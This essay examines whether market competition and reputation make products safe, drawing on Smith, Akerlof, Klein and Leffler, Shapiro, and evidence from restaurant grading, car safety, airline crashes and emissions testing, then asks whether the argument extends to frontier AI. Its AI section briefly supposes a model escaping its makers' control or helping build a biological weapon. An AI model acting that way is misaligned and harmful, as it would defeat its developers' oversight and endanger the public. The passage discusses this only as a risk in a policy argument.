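# Do market competition and profit make products safe, and does the argument hold for AI?

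## What is the argument that markets make products safe?

In economics and in political debate about regulation, the argument that markets make products safe is that firms must sell to earn money, and people do not want goods that poison or burn them. A firm that sells dangerous goods therefore loses buyers to a firm that sells better ones, so nobody has to order it to be careful. Defenders also point out that people came to live longer and own more over the two centuries in which market economies spread. Some now extend the argument to artificial intelligence (AI), reasoning that companies cannot sell AI systems that buyers distrust, so those that want to win the market will have to make their systems safe.

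The argument has two parts: that sellers have an incentive to take care, and that life has improved under market systems. They need different evidence, and a person can accept one without the other. For example, someone might doubt that patients can spot a bad drug and still believe that growing wealth has lengthened lives.

### Why a seller would take care

The incentive strand of the argument is at least as old as Adam Smith's attack on guilds, which could keep out of a trade anyone who had not served a long apprenticeship, usually seven years. In *Inequalities by the Policy of Europe*, a part of *The Wealth of Nations*, Smith (1776) replied that bad work usually comes from fraud rather than lack of skill, and that no apprenticeship prevents fraud. He argued that a workman's customers prevent it: "It is the fear of losing their employment which restrains his frauds." An exclusive guild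 weakens that fear because the townspeople must hire its members however they behave. Smith advised anyone who wanted decent work to order it in the suburbs, where workmen had only their reputation to depend on, and then smuggle it into town.

Market discipline, a modern name for this pressure, means the losses a firm suffers in sales, price or investment when buyers and investors learn that its product is bad. In *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, the American venture capitalist Marc Andreessen (2023) says he believes in market discipline, under which "the seller either learns and changes when the buyer fails to show", or leaves the market. He supports this with a more famous line of Smith's, that "It is not from the benevolence of the butcher, the brewer, or the baker" that people expect their dinner, but from those tradesmen's regard for their own interest.

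That line explains why there is bread in the shop, but not why the bread is safe to eat. The passage about the workman's frauds supports the safety argument much better. Andreessen does not mention product safety when he writes about market discipline, and he even lists "trust and safety" and "risk management" among the names that a campaign against technology has gone by. Buyers may stay away because of a product's price or color, so the safety argument adds to his mechanism the claim that danger also drives them away.

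Buyers often cannot see a product's dangers, which is an obvious difficulty for the argument. Daniel Klein, an economist at George Mason University, centers his defense of free markets on this difficulty in an encyclopedia article for Econlib. He argues that consumers want assurance as well as quality, so producers and middlemen can make money by supplying it. Producers build brand names that they would hate to ruin. Where people buy too rarely to learn from experience, they can rely on a retailer, as a patient relies on the local drug store, which knows Pfizer. Manufacturers pay Underwriters Laboratories to test their electronics, and the testers have reason to stay honest because their business depends on their reputation. Warranties give buyers a claim against the seller after the sale, and rivals advertise each other's faults. Klein also includes tort law, which lets a firm sell first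 but allows people to sue it afterwards for injuries. Careful defenders of "the market" therefore use the term to include certifiers and judges. Adam Smith also thought that the sterling mark on silver plate protected buyers far better than any apprenticeship law, and he presented such marks as the right kind of regulation.

### Why a market society would grow safer

Andreessen also argues from the track record of markets. He writes that they are "by far the most effective way" of ending poverty on a large scale, and that incomes rise quickly even under totalitarian regimes once the rulers let people produce and trade a little more freely.

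The claim that wealth brings safety comes from the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky. In *Richer is Safer* (1981), he observed that almost every rise in wealth between 1870 and 1970 came with more safety from accident and disease. In an article for Econlib, he and Adam Wildavsky explained the link through two strategies for dealing with danger, anticipation and resilience. Anticipation means trying to foresee and block each harm, which takes knowledge that people seldom have. Resilience means letting people try things, seeing what goes wrong, and using money, skill and organization to recover and do better. They described capitalism as incessant, decentralized trial and error that builds up the resources resilience requires.

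This reasoning hardly depends on markets making sellers careful. Even if many firms were careless, the wealth they created might save more lives than their carelessness ended. The reasoning also implies that a rule that slows growth leads to deaths somewhere, even if nobody can name the victims. Andreessen applies the point to AI without qualification, writing that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives."

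### What "safe" means here

Neither strand promises a world without accidents. Economists count a product as safe enough when a further cut in risk would cost more than it is worth to the people who bear the risk. Viscusi (2006), in *Regulation of Health, Safety, and Environmental Risks*, derives this standard from a model of a worker choosing among dangerous jobs, and remarks that the version for products is directly analogous. For a buyer it looks like this. Let s be the safety of the product, P(s) its price, which rises with safety, and π(s) the buyer's chance of surviving its use. The buyer has wealth y. Money brings her utility u if she lives and a smaller utility v, as a bequest, if she dies. She picks the s that makes the following sum as large as possible:

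π(s) · u(y − P(s)) + (1 − π(s)) · v(y − P(s))

At her best choice,

P′(s) / π′(s) = (u − v) / (π · u′ + (1 − π) · v′)

where the primes mark rates of change. The left side is what a little more chance of survival costs her in the shop. The right side is what it is worth to her: the loss from dying, turned into money by dividing it by the expected value of one more dollar. Economists call this amount the value of a statistical life.

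Suppose buyers value safety at $10 million per death prevented. A guard that cuts the risk of death by one in 100,000 is then worth $100 to each buyer. The efficient product includes the guard if it adds $60 to the price, but not if it adds $300. In the second case, about one buyer in 100,000 dies whom the guard would have saved. Viscusi concludes, "The efficient level of risk is not zero in general."

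The model assumes that buyers perceive the risk accurately and that whoever bears the risk is a party to the deal. Someone who lives downwind of a factory may bear its risks without having agreed to a price. The same standard can still cover her if the value of reducing a risk includes what the reduction is worth to everyone exposed, which can justify far more spending on safety than the buyers alone would pay for.

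### The extension to AI

An AI model is a program that gets its abilities from training, in which computers adjust billions of numbers until the program does well on huge collections of examples. Large language models, the kind behind Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's ChatGPT, write text and computer code and can operate software for a user. A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable models of its time, as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google do. Such a company can sell access to a model, and it can also use the model in its own work before selling it or without ever selling it. This internal use is called internal deployment.

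Many harms from AI models are ordinary in scale, such as an invented fact or a leaked file. Frontier developers and their critics also worry about catastrophic harm, which is so large or irreversible that the firm, and perhaps society, cannot recover and correct the mistake. A model could cause such harm by helping someone build a biological weapon or by escaping its makers' control.

Anthropic's leaders argue that safety helps a company commercially. "It's actually really good for business to be safe," the company's president, Daniela Amodei, told an audience at Stanford, according to The Stanford Daily's *Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei urges students to combine innovation with responsibility* (2026). Kahn (2025), in *Anthropic is all in on ‘AI safety’*, quotes her brother Dario, the chief executive, as saying, "Businesses value trust and reliability." In Time's *Inside Anthropic*,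 he also argues that the way his company competes can set off a "race to the top" on safety. The Amodeis sell the product they are praising, so their statements are weak evidence of how buyers behave. Daniela Amodei also acknowledged that customers want each new model quickly and that her company has to tell them to wait while necessary security patching continues.

A bolder version of the argument concerns the most dangerous systems. In *Want to win the AGI race?*, published in March 2023, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that even a developer who cared only about winning should invest heavily in alignment, the work of making models adhere to human intentions and instructions. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, a system about as capable as people across most intellectual work.) In February 2020 society seemed to be ignoring covid, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown.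 Aschenbrenner expects public opinion to turn in a similar way once AI systems frighten people. After that, no company would be able, or allowed, to release a system that people widely believed to have a 10% chance of destroying humanity. But developers align their models by having people supervise them, and people cannot supervise a model that produces 100,000 lines of code too complicated for them to understand. Alignment could therefore become the "binding constraint" on releasing the most powerful systems. Even if this happened in only half of all possible futures, he notes, a solution would be enormously valuable. The Center for AI Policy's *You Can't Win the AI Arms Race Without Better Alignment* applies the same reasoning to rivalry between states, arguing that America cannot truly win with systems that do not loyally pursue its goals.

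This may not be much of a market argument, because customers play a small part in it. The people who hold up the release are journalists, employees, directors and government officials. Aschenbrenner compares the developer's position with that of a company submitting a drug to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which must approve a medicine before Americans can buy it. Klein names the FDA as the case of harmful suppression that economists have documented best. On Aschenbrenner's account, then, alignment is profitable largely because people other than customers can stop a release. What they can stop is deployment to the world, so a company that used an unaligned model only in its own laboratory might never face their opposition. Aschenbrenner also wrote the post to persuade developers to spend much more on alignment than they were spending, which counts against the view that the profit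 motive had already led them to spend enough. A defender can answer that firms in a young industry misjudge their own interest and will learn better.

### Six premises

Taken together, the two strands and their extension to AI rest on six premises.

1. Buyers value safety. They will pay more, wait longer or put up with some inconvenience for a lower risk. The buyer in Viscusi's model does so up to a point, and the argument needs that point to lie high enough to matter.

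2. Buyers, or someone they trust, can tell safe from unsafe. Klein's retailers and testers exist to make this true. It is hardest for a credence good, a product whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it. Mistakes can run in either direction: after the discovery of benzene in Perrier's bottled water, Viscusi thinks, the public probably overrated a small risk, and the brand never won back its earlier market share.

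3. People whom a product harms can make the firm pay. A dissatisfied buyer can go elsewhere or sue. External harm falls on people who are neither the seller nor the buyer, and they have no custom to withdraw, so for them the premise depends mostly on the courts.

4. Competition strengthens the incentive. This is Smith's point about the suburbs. It holds where a firm wins more business by being safer than by being cheaper or earlier.

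5. Failures are survivable, so firms learn. Andreessen's seller has to be around to change, and resilience in the Wildavskys' sense means bouncing back. Aaron Wildavsky did not set catastrophes aside as an exception. A review of his book *Searching for Safety* from the Cato Institute describes it as focused on risks of low probability and high severity.

6. The historical record shows that this works, and AI resembles the products in that record. The AI researcher Yann LeCun's comparison of AI with jet engines depends on the resemblance, which even a flawless record for engines could not establish.

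Some of these premises can stand in for others. If courts made a firm pay in full for every injury, it would have reason to take care even if its buyers knew nothing about the risks, so a weak second premise would matter less. The fifth premise is harder to replace. Lost sales and court judgments come after the harm. Fear of them may restrain a firm that foresees the danger, but a firm that doesn't foresee it needs a chance to correct its mistake afterward.

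### Help, suffice, or do better?

"Markets make products safe" can mean that markets help make products safe, that markets are enough to make them safe, or that markets do better than the alternatives, so defenders and critics often argue about different claims.

The claim that markets help make products safe means that the prospect of lost sales makes at least some firms more careful. Hardly anyone disputes this, and it is compatible with a large role for government. In Noahpinion's *Thoughts on techno-optimism*, the economics writer Noah Smith endorses Andreessen's manifesto but credits "consumer protections" with making meat, cars and air travel safe for the public. He calls himself an active optimist, someone who expects technology to do good if people choose the right policies. In Faster, Please!'s *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, James Pethokoukis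 defends the manifesto's account of growth but still gives government a big role, for instance in basic research.

Markets suffice if buyers, certifiers and courts reduce risk to the efficient level, leaving a regulator nothing useful to add. That requires nearly all six premises to hold at once. Viscusi grants that perfectly functioning markets would leave no need for government regulation of risk, then reviews how real markets fall short.

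A market failure does not by itself refute the claim that markets do better than the alternatives. Viscusi warns that an imperfect market does not show that any particular regulation would improve matters. Nor does a bad regulation show that the market would have got the risk right. Friedman makes the strongest form of the comparison in *Who Protects the Consumer?*, which argues that alternative sources of supply protect the consumer, while consumer legislation benefits reformers, special interests and the agencies themselves. Klein argues that a rule of "banned until permitted" removes many good products along with the few bad ones. He repeats Milton Friedman's 1962 challenge to explain why, if buyers lack information, the government should do more than issue certificates and leave people free to buy uncertified goods. Klein writes that, to his knowledge, nobody has ever offered a counterargument.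 The challenge is strong when only the buyer bears the risk, but a certificate that the buyer is free to ignore does nothing to protect strangers whom the product can injure.

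## When does selling an unsafe product cost a firm more than it saves?

The saw guard in the earlier example costs $60 to fit and is worth $100 to each buyer. If buyers can see whether a saw has the guard and know what it does, a firm that leaves it off saves $60 but must cut its price by $100 to keep them. So when buyers know the risk, an unsafe product costs a firm more than it saves whenever they value the missing safety at more than it costs to provide. This is true even if the firm's reputation doesn't suffer. The argument runs into difficulty when buyers can't see whether a saw has the guard.

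### Buyers who cannot tell

Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970) shows how a market can fail when sellers know the quality of their goods and buyers know only the average. In dollar terms, suppose used cars are worth between $0 and $2,000 to their owners, with values spread evenly, and 50% more to buyers. Every car should then be sold. But at a price of $1,000, only owners who value their cars at less than $1,000 will sell. Those cars are worth an average of $500 to their owners and $750 to a buyer, so nobody will pay $1,000. If the price drops to $750, owners of the better cars withdraw them, and the average remaining car is worth only about $560 to a buyer. Each price cut removes the best remaining cars and leaves the average worth less to a buyer than the new price, so nobody trades at any price. If buyers knew each car's quality and had enough money to buy them all, trade would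 create an average gain of $500 per car.

Akerlof's cars are already good or bad when their owners sell them, but a manufacturer decides how safe to make its product, and buyers' ignorance distorts that decision. If buyers can't see whether a product has a safety guard, a firm that fits one gets the same price as a firm that leaves it off. The guard raises the average quality of what's on sale, so the reward for it is mostly shared among all sellers. Akerlof mentions Indian housewives who had to pick stones out of rice from the local bazaar. Someone had deliberately added the stones, which were the same color and shape as the grains. He counts the honest business that such cheating drives out as part of the cost of dishonesty.

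Akerlof lists some reasons why most markets don't collapse, including guarantees, licenses and brand names. A brand name lets buyers retaliate by no longer buying the brand. He noticed that chain restaurants in America are mostly on highways between cities, where few customers are local. A traveler who knows the chain can expect a better hamburger there than at the average local restaurant, while locals know where to find something they like more.

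A buyer can retaliate only if she finds out that she got a bad product. In 1970 the economist Phillip Nelson separated goods whose quality buyers can judge by inspecting them (search goods) from goods they can judge only by using them (experience goods). Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, added credence goods, whose quality buyers may be unable to judge even after use. *The Economics of Credence Goods* (Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, 2011) gives clothes as an example of a search good and wine as an example of an experience good, and lists car repairs, medical treatment and software among credence goods. A driver whose car runs again may still not know whether it needed the new part.

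One product can have all three kinds of quality. A buyer can judge a car's color in the showroom and its comfort on the first long drive, but most owners never learn how well it would protect them in a bad crash. Safety in rare accidents is therefore close to a credence quality for the individual owner, though someone who collects the records of a million owners may be able to measure it.

### The price of honesty

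Klein and Leffler (1981), in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, asked when the threat of losing customers is enough to keep a firm honest. They left out the courts and assumed that managers care only about money. They also assumed that if a firm cheats one customer, every customer knows by the next period and none of them buys that kind of good from it again. They found that even under these conditions, which are very favorable to market discipline, a firm selling at the ordinary competitive price will cheat.

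Suppose a safe unit costs H to make and an unsafe one that looks the same costs L, which is less. Competition pushes the price of the safe product down to H. At that price an honest firm makes no profit, so it has nothing to lose when its customers leave. If it secretly makes the unsafe version, it gains H − L on each unit until someone finds out. Buyers who understand this will pay only L for anything whose safety they cannot check, so no firm makes the safe version, even though buyers would gladly have paid H for it.

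Honesty can pay only if the price p is above H. Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, gives the condition in its simplest form. An honest firm earns p − H on each unit in every period. If it cheats now, it loses that income from the next period onward. At an interest rate of r per period, the lost income is worth (p − H)/r today, because a sum of that size would yield p − H every period. The firm stays honest if this loss is at least as large as what it saves by cheating once:

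(p − H) / r ≥ H − L

which is the same as

p ≥ H + r(H − L)

The extra r(H − L) is the smallest reputation premium that deters a firm from cutting quality. This premium is the margin above cost that the firm would lose if buyers caught it. Klein and Leffler compare it to "protection money" that consumers pay to be treated honestly. They credit the idea to Adam Smith, who thought that goldsmiths and jewelers earned more than equally skilled workmen because customers had to trust them with precious materials. *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations* (Shapiro, 1983), the published version of Shapiro's paper, adds that the premium also repays firms for building a reputation. A newcomer has to sell its safe product at the price of an unsafe one until buyers learn that it is safe.

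Suppose a safe unit costs $100 to make, an unsafe one costs $80, and the interest rate is 10% a year. If cheating always came to light within a year, a price of $102 would be just enough to remove the firm's incentive to sell unsafe units. A competitive industry could plausibly sustain that 2% margin, so reputation would then be a powerful safeguard that added little to the price.

### Rare failures

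Leaving out a safety feature does not always come to light within a year. Most saws without a guard never kill anybody, and when one does, people may blame the user. Let q be the chance that buyers discover the cheating in any one period. The next step is a derivation that neither paper sets out in this form. The firm still saves H − L by cheating, but it now loses its future income only with probability q, so honesty pays if

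q · (p − H) / r ≥ H − L

or

p ≥ H + (r/q)(H − L)

A firm that plans to keep cheating until it is caught has the same threshold, because it faces the same choice every year. Shapiro had already derived the same factor in a variation on his model where buyers sometimes fail to observe the true quality of what they bought. He divides r by the chance that they do observe it, and gives safety features as his example of an attribute that is hard to detect even after purchase.

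With the same costs and a 5% chance of discovery each year, the lowest price that keeps the firm honest rises from $102 to $140. With a 1% chance, it is $300, three times what the product costs to make. These figures are illustrative, but they show how quickly the required price rises as discovery becomes less likely. The future income at stake must be at least (H − L)/q, so a firm with a 1% chance of being caught must stand to lose at least a hundred times what it saves.

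Delay in learning a product's quality has a similar effect, which Shapiro also considers. If the harm always comes to light, but only after twenty years, as it might with a slow poison, his formula gives a price of about $215 in this example. Buyers also sometimes blame a careful firm for an accident because they cannot tell bad luck from carelessness. Being careful then protects the firm's reputation less, so the premium has to be higher still.

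Buyers may not be willing to pay so much. Someone who values the extra safety at $50 would pay the extra $20 it costs to make. But at a 5% chance of discovery, the safe product sells for $140 and the openly unsafe one for $80. The $60 difference is more than the safety is worth to her, so she buys the unsafe one. Klein and Leffler acknowledge that the premium can exceed what better quality is worth to buyers, and that firms may then not produce the better product at all. They expect this to matter less for drugs, because taking more of a poor drug is no substitute for taking a good one.

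They also concede that a government minimum standard may be a cheaper way to assure quality when contracts are costly to write and enforce and the premium is high. Shapiro's formula shows why. If inspectors can enforce a standard that raises the cost of making the worst legal product from $80 to $90, cheating saves $10 instead of $20. At a 5% chance of discovery, the price of a trustworthy product then falls from $140 to $120. Buyers who knowingly preferred the cheapest kind are worse off because they can no longer get it.

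### What competition does to the margin

A firm earning $40 on a product that costs $100 to make will attract rivals, whose obvious move is to charge $130. In Klein and Leffler's basic model, buyers refuse this offer because they know what each version costs to make and can work out that a firm charging $130 would gain by cheating. For a rare failure, they would also need to know q, which hardly anybody does, perhaps not even the firm. Buyers who wrongly believe that cheating is always discovered will think a price of $102 is enough to deter it, so a firm can charge $102, take the business and leave out the guard.

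Even if the price holds, the profits should draw in new firms. Klein and Leffler argue that firms compete these profits away by investing in their brands. The money has to go into things with no resale value, such as an expensive sign with the firm's name on it, so that the firm cannot recover it if customers leave. In the 5% case, the firm would sink $400 for every unit it expects to sell in a year, making its $40 margin an ordinary 10% return. New firms would then have no reason to enter, but the firm would still lose the $400 if buyers caught it cheating. Investment in a factory or machine that is hard to resell can partly serve the same purpose.

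This is a good explanation of how a premium can survive free entry, but it doesn't make the premium any smaller. In the 1% case the firm would have to sink $2,000 for each unit of yearly sales, twenty times the cost of making one. It is also unclear why a single firm would buy the sign. *Can High Prices Ensure Product Quality* concludes that such spending does not raise the firm's profit if quality cutting is the only problem. It becomes worthwhile when firms have different costs and buyers cannot tell which firms have low costs, because a low-cost firm can then reveal itself by spending conspicuously.

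Klein and Leffler give a related explanation of advertising. Nelson had argued in *Advertising as Information* that, for experience qualities, an advertisement informs buyers mainly by showing that the firm advertises. Klein and Leffler add that heavy advertising pays only if the firm expects large margins on future sales, so buyers can infer from it that the firm has a lot to lose. They note that unbranded products had 7% of the market for regular aspirin but only 1% of the market for children's aspirin, as if parents who thought all aspirin was alike still paid for the brand when buying it for their children. These figures fit the theory's account of what buyers want, but they don't show that the branded tablets were any safer.

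If firms need a profit margin to have a reason to protect their reputations, some limits on competition may help. Klein and Leffler mention Coors, whose unpasteurized beer had to stay cold. Coors apparently gave wholesalers exclusive territories and kept retail prices up so that the firms handling the beer earned enough to make refrigerating it worthwhile. In *Leveraging of Reputation through Umbrella Branding*, Rasmusen (2012) argues that a firm can use its reputation in one product to make its promises about another product believable, but only if it has a monopoly on at least one of them. Such a firm may be able to promise high quality at a lower price than its competitive rivals can.

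Dulleck and colleagues tested competition and reputation in a laboratory experiment with 936 participants. Sellers knew whether a customer needed a cheap or an expensive treatment, but the customer did not. The researchers varied whether customers could choose among sellers, whether they could recognize a seller they had dealt with before, and whether sellers had to provide adequate treatment. Competition lowered prices and increased trade, but it made the market more efficient only when sellers had to provide adequate treatment, because otherwise they often sold customers too little. Letting customers recognize sellers had little effect. An earlier experiment by Huck, Lünser and Tyran used an experience good, whose quality buyers can judge after buying it. Reputation improved the outcome in that experiment, and competition improved it further. Together, the experiments suggest that reputation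 is much less effective when buyers do not know what they need. This evidence is limited because customers in Dulleck and colleagues' experiment could not learn how a seller had treated other people, as they often can outside a laboratory.

Competition can also raise quality when buyers know very little. Wolitzky (2026), in *Competition with Imperfectly Observed Offers*, studies a market with a fixed price, such as health care for insured patients, in which buyers get an imprecise impression of each seller's quality before they choose. With more rivals, a seller who cuts quality is less likely to make the best impression, so it gains less from the cut. Depending on the conditions, more sellers lead either to better quality or to buyers who are more willing to trust. The result differs from Klein and Leffler's partly because nobody can undercut the fixed price and buyers have some evidence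 before they pay. Wolitzky finds that if the impressions are too imprecise, no trade takes place however many sellers there are.

### What the condition takes for granted

The reputation condition depends on repeat sales, either to the same customers or to new ones who hear what happened to earlier buyers. If customers come back only once every ten years and nobody learns anything in between, the relevant interest rate is the ten-year rate, which is about 159% at 10% a year. The price then has to be about $132 instead of $102, even if cheating always comes to light by the time customers return. Klein and Leffler think chains and firms with many products have an advantage here, because a customer who is disappointed once can punish the whole company soon afterward.

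The firm must also expect to stay in business long enough to earn its future income. Klein and Leffler show that if everyone knows when the firm will close, no premium can stop it from cheating. It will cheat in the last period because it has no later sales to lose. Buyers expect this and will pay only for the unsafe version in that period, so the firm has no future premium to lose by cheating in the period before. The same reasoning applies to every earlier period. An uncertain closing date avoids this problem but still weakens the incentive. If the firm in the 5% case also has a one-in-five chance each year of closing for unrelated reasons, the price it needs rises from $140 to $250. A struggling company, or one racing to be first, may care very little about its reputation ten years from now.

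The condition has no term for the amount of damage. A disaster that kills thousands is more likely to be discovered than one that kills a single customer, which raises q. But once buyers have left, the firm has no more future income to lose, so further deaths cost it nothing unless a court makes it pay.

Finally, the condition assumes that the harm falls on buyers. People who do not buy from the firm cannot take their business elsewhere, so if buyers do not care about them, there is no chance that discovery of the harm will reduce the firm's sales, and no price is high enough to make the firm careful. Some buyers care about third parties, and pay more for tuna from boats that spare dolphins. But they cannot taste the difference, so the safety of the dolphins is also a credence quality.

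## What does the record of cars, aircraft, food and medicines show?

If the reputation condition is right, firms should take more care once buyers are more likely to notice a bad product. In 1998, Los Angeles County made kitchen hygiene easier for diners to judge. Its inspectors had scored restaurant kitchens for years, but restaurants did not have to show diners the results. A month after a local television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of dirty kitchens, the county's supervisors voted to make restaurants post the results on cards in their windows. The cards showed an A for 90 points or more, a B for 80 to 89, a C for 70 to 79, and the numerical score for anything lower.

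### Restaurants that had to post a grade

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality* (2003), matched the inspection scores of 13,544 restaurants with their confidential sales-tax records. Inspectors visited at random times, so restaurants still waiting for their first hygiene grade card served as a comparison group. Before the cards were introduced, a restaurant's revenue did not change with its hygiene score. Once cards were compulsory, revenue rose 5.7% at A-grade restaurants (nearly $15,000 a year for an average one), rose 0.7% at B-grade restaurants and fell 1% at C-grade ones.

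The average score also rose, from about 75 points to 90, though Jin and Leslie attributed most of the rise to changes in how inspectors marked and 4.4 points to the cards. In cities that let owners choose whether to display the card, scores rose by 3.25 points, perhaps because owners expected the cards to become compulsory.

Cleanliness therefore went unrewarded until the government published the information, which took a lot of work to produce. According to the Transparency Policy Project, the county carried out about 75,000 inspections in 2003.

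Whether the food became safer is less certain. Inspectors may have marked more generously once a low score could hurt a business. Jin and Leslie tried to rule this out with hospital records, which seemed to show that the cards had cut admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading* (Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader, 2019) extended the hospital data from 5 years to 26 and found that a huge salmonella outbreak had hit Southern California before the cards arrived. Admissions in Los Angeles were already falling as the outbreak faded. The original method also found the same "effect" in neighboring counties that had not changed their grading.

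In their reply, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that admissions fell relative to central and northern California, but acknowledged that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant. They suggested that the Los Angeles cards might also have improved restaurants in nearby areas. That is possible, but the same pattern would appear if the cards had no effect on health.

Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the revenue figures, and other evidence also suggests that diners respond to hygiene scores. *Digitizing Disclosure* reports an experiment in San Francisco in which posting the scores on the review site Yelp cut purchase intentions at low-scoring restaurants by 12% relative to other restaurants. A prominent warning cut purchase intentions by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second warning.

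Before the cards, chain restaurants in Los Angeles were cleaner on average than independent ones, as Klein and Leffler's theory would predict. But Jin and Leslie reported in *Choices* (2005) that franchised branches tended to be dirtier than company-owned ones. A franchisee who skimps on cleaning keeps all of the savings, while the whole chain shares the damage to its reputation. In *Reputational Incentives For Restaurant Hygiene* (2009), they concluded that reputation does encourage hygiene but may be "a poor substitute for full information."

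### Safety features that carmakers chose to fit

Crash tests do for cars roughly what the cards did for restaurants. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road-safety agency, began crashing new cars and publishing the results in 1979. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which insurers fund, added a tougher test in 1995, in which only part of the car's front hits the barrier. No federal rule required cars to do well in it, yet carmakers redesigned their models until nearly all of them earned the top rating. The institute estimates that drivers of cars with its top rating are 46% less likely to die in a frontal crash than drivers of cars with its lowest.

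Carmakers also tailored their cars to the institute's tests. In 2012 it introduced a test that struck a narrow strip of the front on the driver's side, and they strengthened that side. In 2016 it tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had the top rating for the driver's side, and only one protected the passenger equally well. In an article from Stanford Graduate School of Business (2005), Leslie warned that health plans might respond to grading in a similar way, pursuing the best grade even if it measured the wrong things.

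*Historical Analysis of Costs and Benefits of FMVSS* (Simons, Blincoe and Kahane, 2024) provides the best available estimate of how much carmakers do for safety without being forced. It covers technologies subject to the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards (FMVSS) for new vehicles, which took effect in 1968. From 1968 to 2019, these technologies produced an estimated $17.3 trillion in benefits, including avoided losses in quality of life, and cost a little over $1 trillion. The rules accounted for 56% of the costs and 63% of the net benefits. The other 37% of the net benefits, about $6 trillion, came from features that carmakers fitted voluntarily.

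Electronic stability control, which brakes individual wheels to stop a skid, spread through both carmakers' own choices and regulation. Carmakers had fitted it to 29% of new American vehicles by the 2006 model year and planned to reach 71% by 2011. A rule from the federal regulator, NHTSA, made it universal.

This is strong evidence that markets help, but it does little to show that they are enough. The shares imply that each dollar spent under the rules yielded roughly a third more net benefit than a dollar spent voluntarily, so carmakers were leaving out equipment that was well worth its cost. The split between voluntary and required spending rests on assumptions about what carmakers would have done without a rule, and a company that fits a device early because it expects a mandate appears to have acted voluntarily. NHTSA also published this assessment of its own standards.

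### Investors and passengers after an air crash

A passenger cannot inspect an airline's maintenance or its pilots' training, but investors might judge them for her, since a fall in the airline's share price after a crash reflects their estimate of the future profit it has lost. Mitchell and Maloney, in *Crisis in the Cockpit?* (1989), studied 56 accidents between 1964 and 1987. After the 34 that involved pilot error, the airline's shares fell by about 1.6% in a day and 2.3% in two days, a loss of $22 million to $31 million in 1990 dollars. After the 22 where the airline was not at fault, the drop was about half as large and very imprecisely measured.

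Mitchell and Maloney concluded that investors punish carelessness rather than bad luck, as market discipline should. Their data give some support to this conclusion but do not establish it, because chance could explain the difference in losses between careless and unlucky companies. They also traced between a third and a half of the loss to higher insurance premiums. The rest may reflect damage to reputation.

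Borenstein and Zimmerman's *Market Incentives for Safe Commercial Airline Operation* (1988) examined whether passengers avoided airlines that had crashes. It found virtually no response to crashes before 1978, when the government still controlled fares and routes. For 13 crashes between 1978 and 1985, the airline lost traffic equal to about 10% to 15% of one month's total, spread over four months but mostly in the first two. This estimate was only marginally statistically significant.

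These penalties are small compared with the harm. At $10 million per death prevented, the value used earlier for the saw guard, a crash that kills 100 people causes $1 billion of harm. The largest average loss Mitchell and Maloney found is less than $80 million in today's money. Airlines face other costs too, but insurers pay much of them. Salon's *An American Airlines jet crashed but the company's stock didn't* (2025) puts payments to victims' families at $2.4 million to $4.1 million per passenger.

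A small fall in an airline's share price after a crash can be compatible with a strong deterrent. Investors know that careful airlines occasionally crash, so they may learn little from one accident. They might punish a reckless airline so severely that none dares to be reckless, or they might hardly react. Share prices after ordinary crashes cannot show which is true. Scheraga and Ornstein, in *Market forces and airline safety*, took the pessimistic view that the price movements reflect short-term trading and give airlines no direct motive to improve.

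The evidence on aircraft manufacturers is mixed. *Market Forces and Commercial Aircraft Safety* (Chalk, 1987) found that a manufacturer lost $21.3 million on average when a fatal crash cast doubt on the structure of its aircraft. Chalk concluded that regulators and courts could not account for the whole loss. But one disaster weighs heavily in that average. In 1979 a McDonnell Douglas DC-10 crashed in Chicago, killing 273 people, and the company lost about 10% of its market value in four days. It lost another 10% when the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded every DC-10, so investors were partly pricing in what the regulator would do. *Post-accident stock returns of aircraft manufacturers based on potential fault* (Krieger and Chen, 2015) used a more recent sample and found a typical drop of only half a percent, though the result differed sharply depending on whether the manufacturer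 might be to blame.

After another DC-10 crashed at Sioux City in 1989, about one in three travelers who would have booked a flight on a DC-10 avoided the plane during the first two weeks. After eight weeks, bookings were back within 10% of their earlier level.

Airlines also provide a test of whether price competition makes products less safe. In 1978 Congress began freeing American airlines to set their own fares and routes. McKenzie (1991), in *Making Sense of the Airline Safety Debate*, reported that major domestic airlines averaged 46.5 accidents a year from 1955 to 1977 and 21.6 from 1978 to 1990, although people flew far more in the later period. The accident rate had been falling for decades, and it stayed close to that trend. Cheaper tickets also led some people to fly instead of driving, which is much more dangerous than flying. McKenzie and a colleague estimated that this saved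 almost 1,700 lives a year, while a calculation he based on more cautious FAA figures gives 27 a year.

Fierce price competition evidently did not make flying more dangerous overall. But McKenzie himself points out that "safety was never deregulated," since the FAA kept its rules and inspectors throughout. There was also some sign that financial pressure made airlines less safe, as critics feared. Among 35 American carriers between 1957 and 1986, lower profits were followed by more accidents the next year, especially at small and medium-sized airlines. A carrier with an operating margin of 10% instead of 5% could expect over 15% fewer fatal accidents.

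### Customers who want the harmful version

In New York State, private garages test whether cars pollute too much. The state fixes the price of a test, so garages cannot compete by charging less, and a driver with an old car mainly wants it to pass. In *Customer-Driven Misconduct*, Bennett, Pierce and colleagues (2013) analyzed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages from 2007 to 2010. Drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the next year, and those who left took their repair business with them, so garages had a strong incentive to pass cars.

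Each additional garage within 0.2 miles raised the pass rate by about 0.09 percentage points, after controls for the car's model, age and mileage. About 93% of cars passed, so for each extra rival, roughly one in a hundred cars that would have failed passed instead. The effect is modest, and garages do not choose their locations at random, so something other than competition could explain it. But Bennett and colleagues had a good comparison group in garages that tested only their own organization's vehicles. These garages had no customers to lose, and they did not become more lenient when rivals were nearby. New garages, which needed to win customers, responded most strongly to competition.

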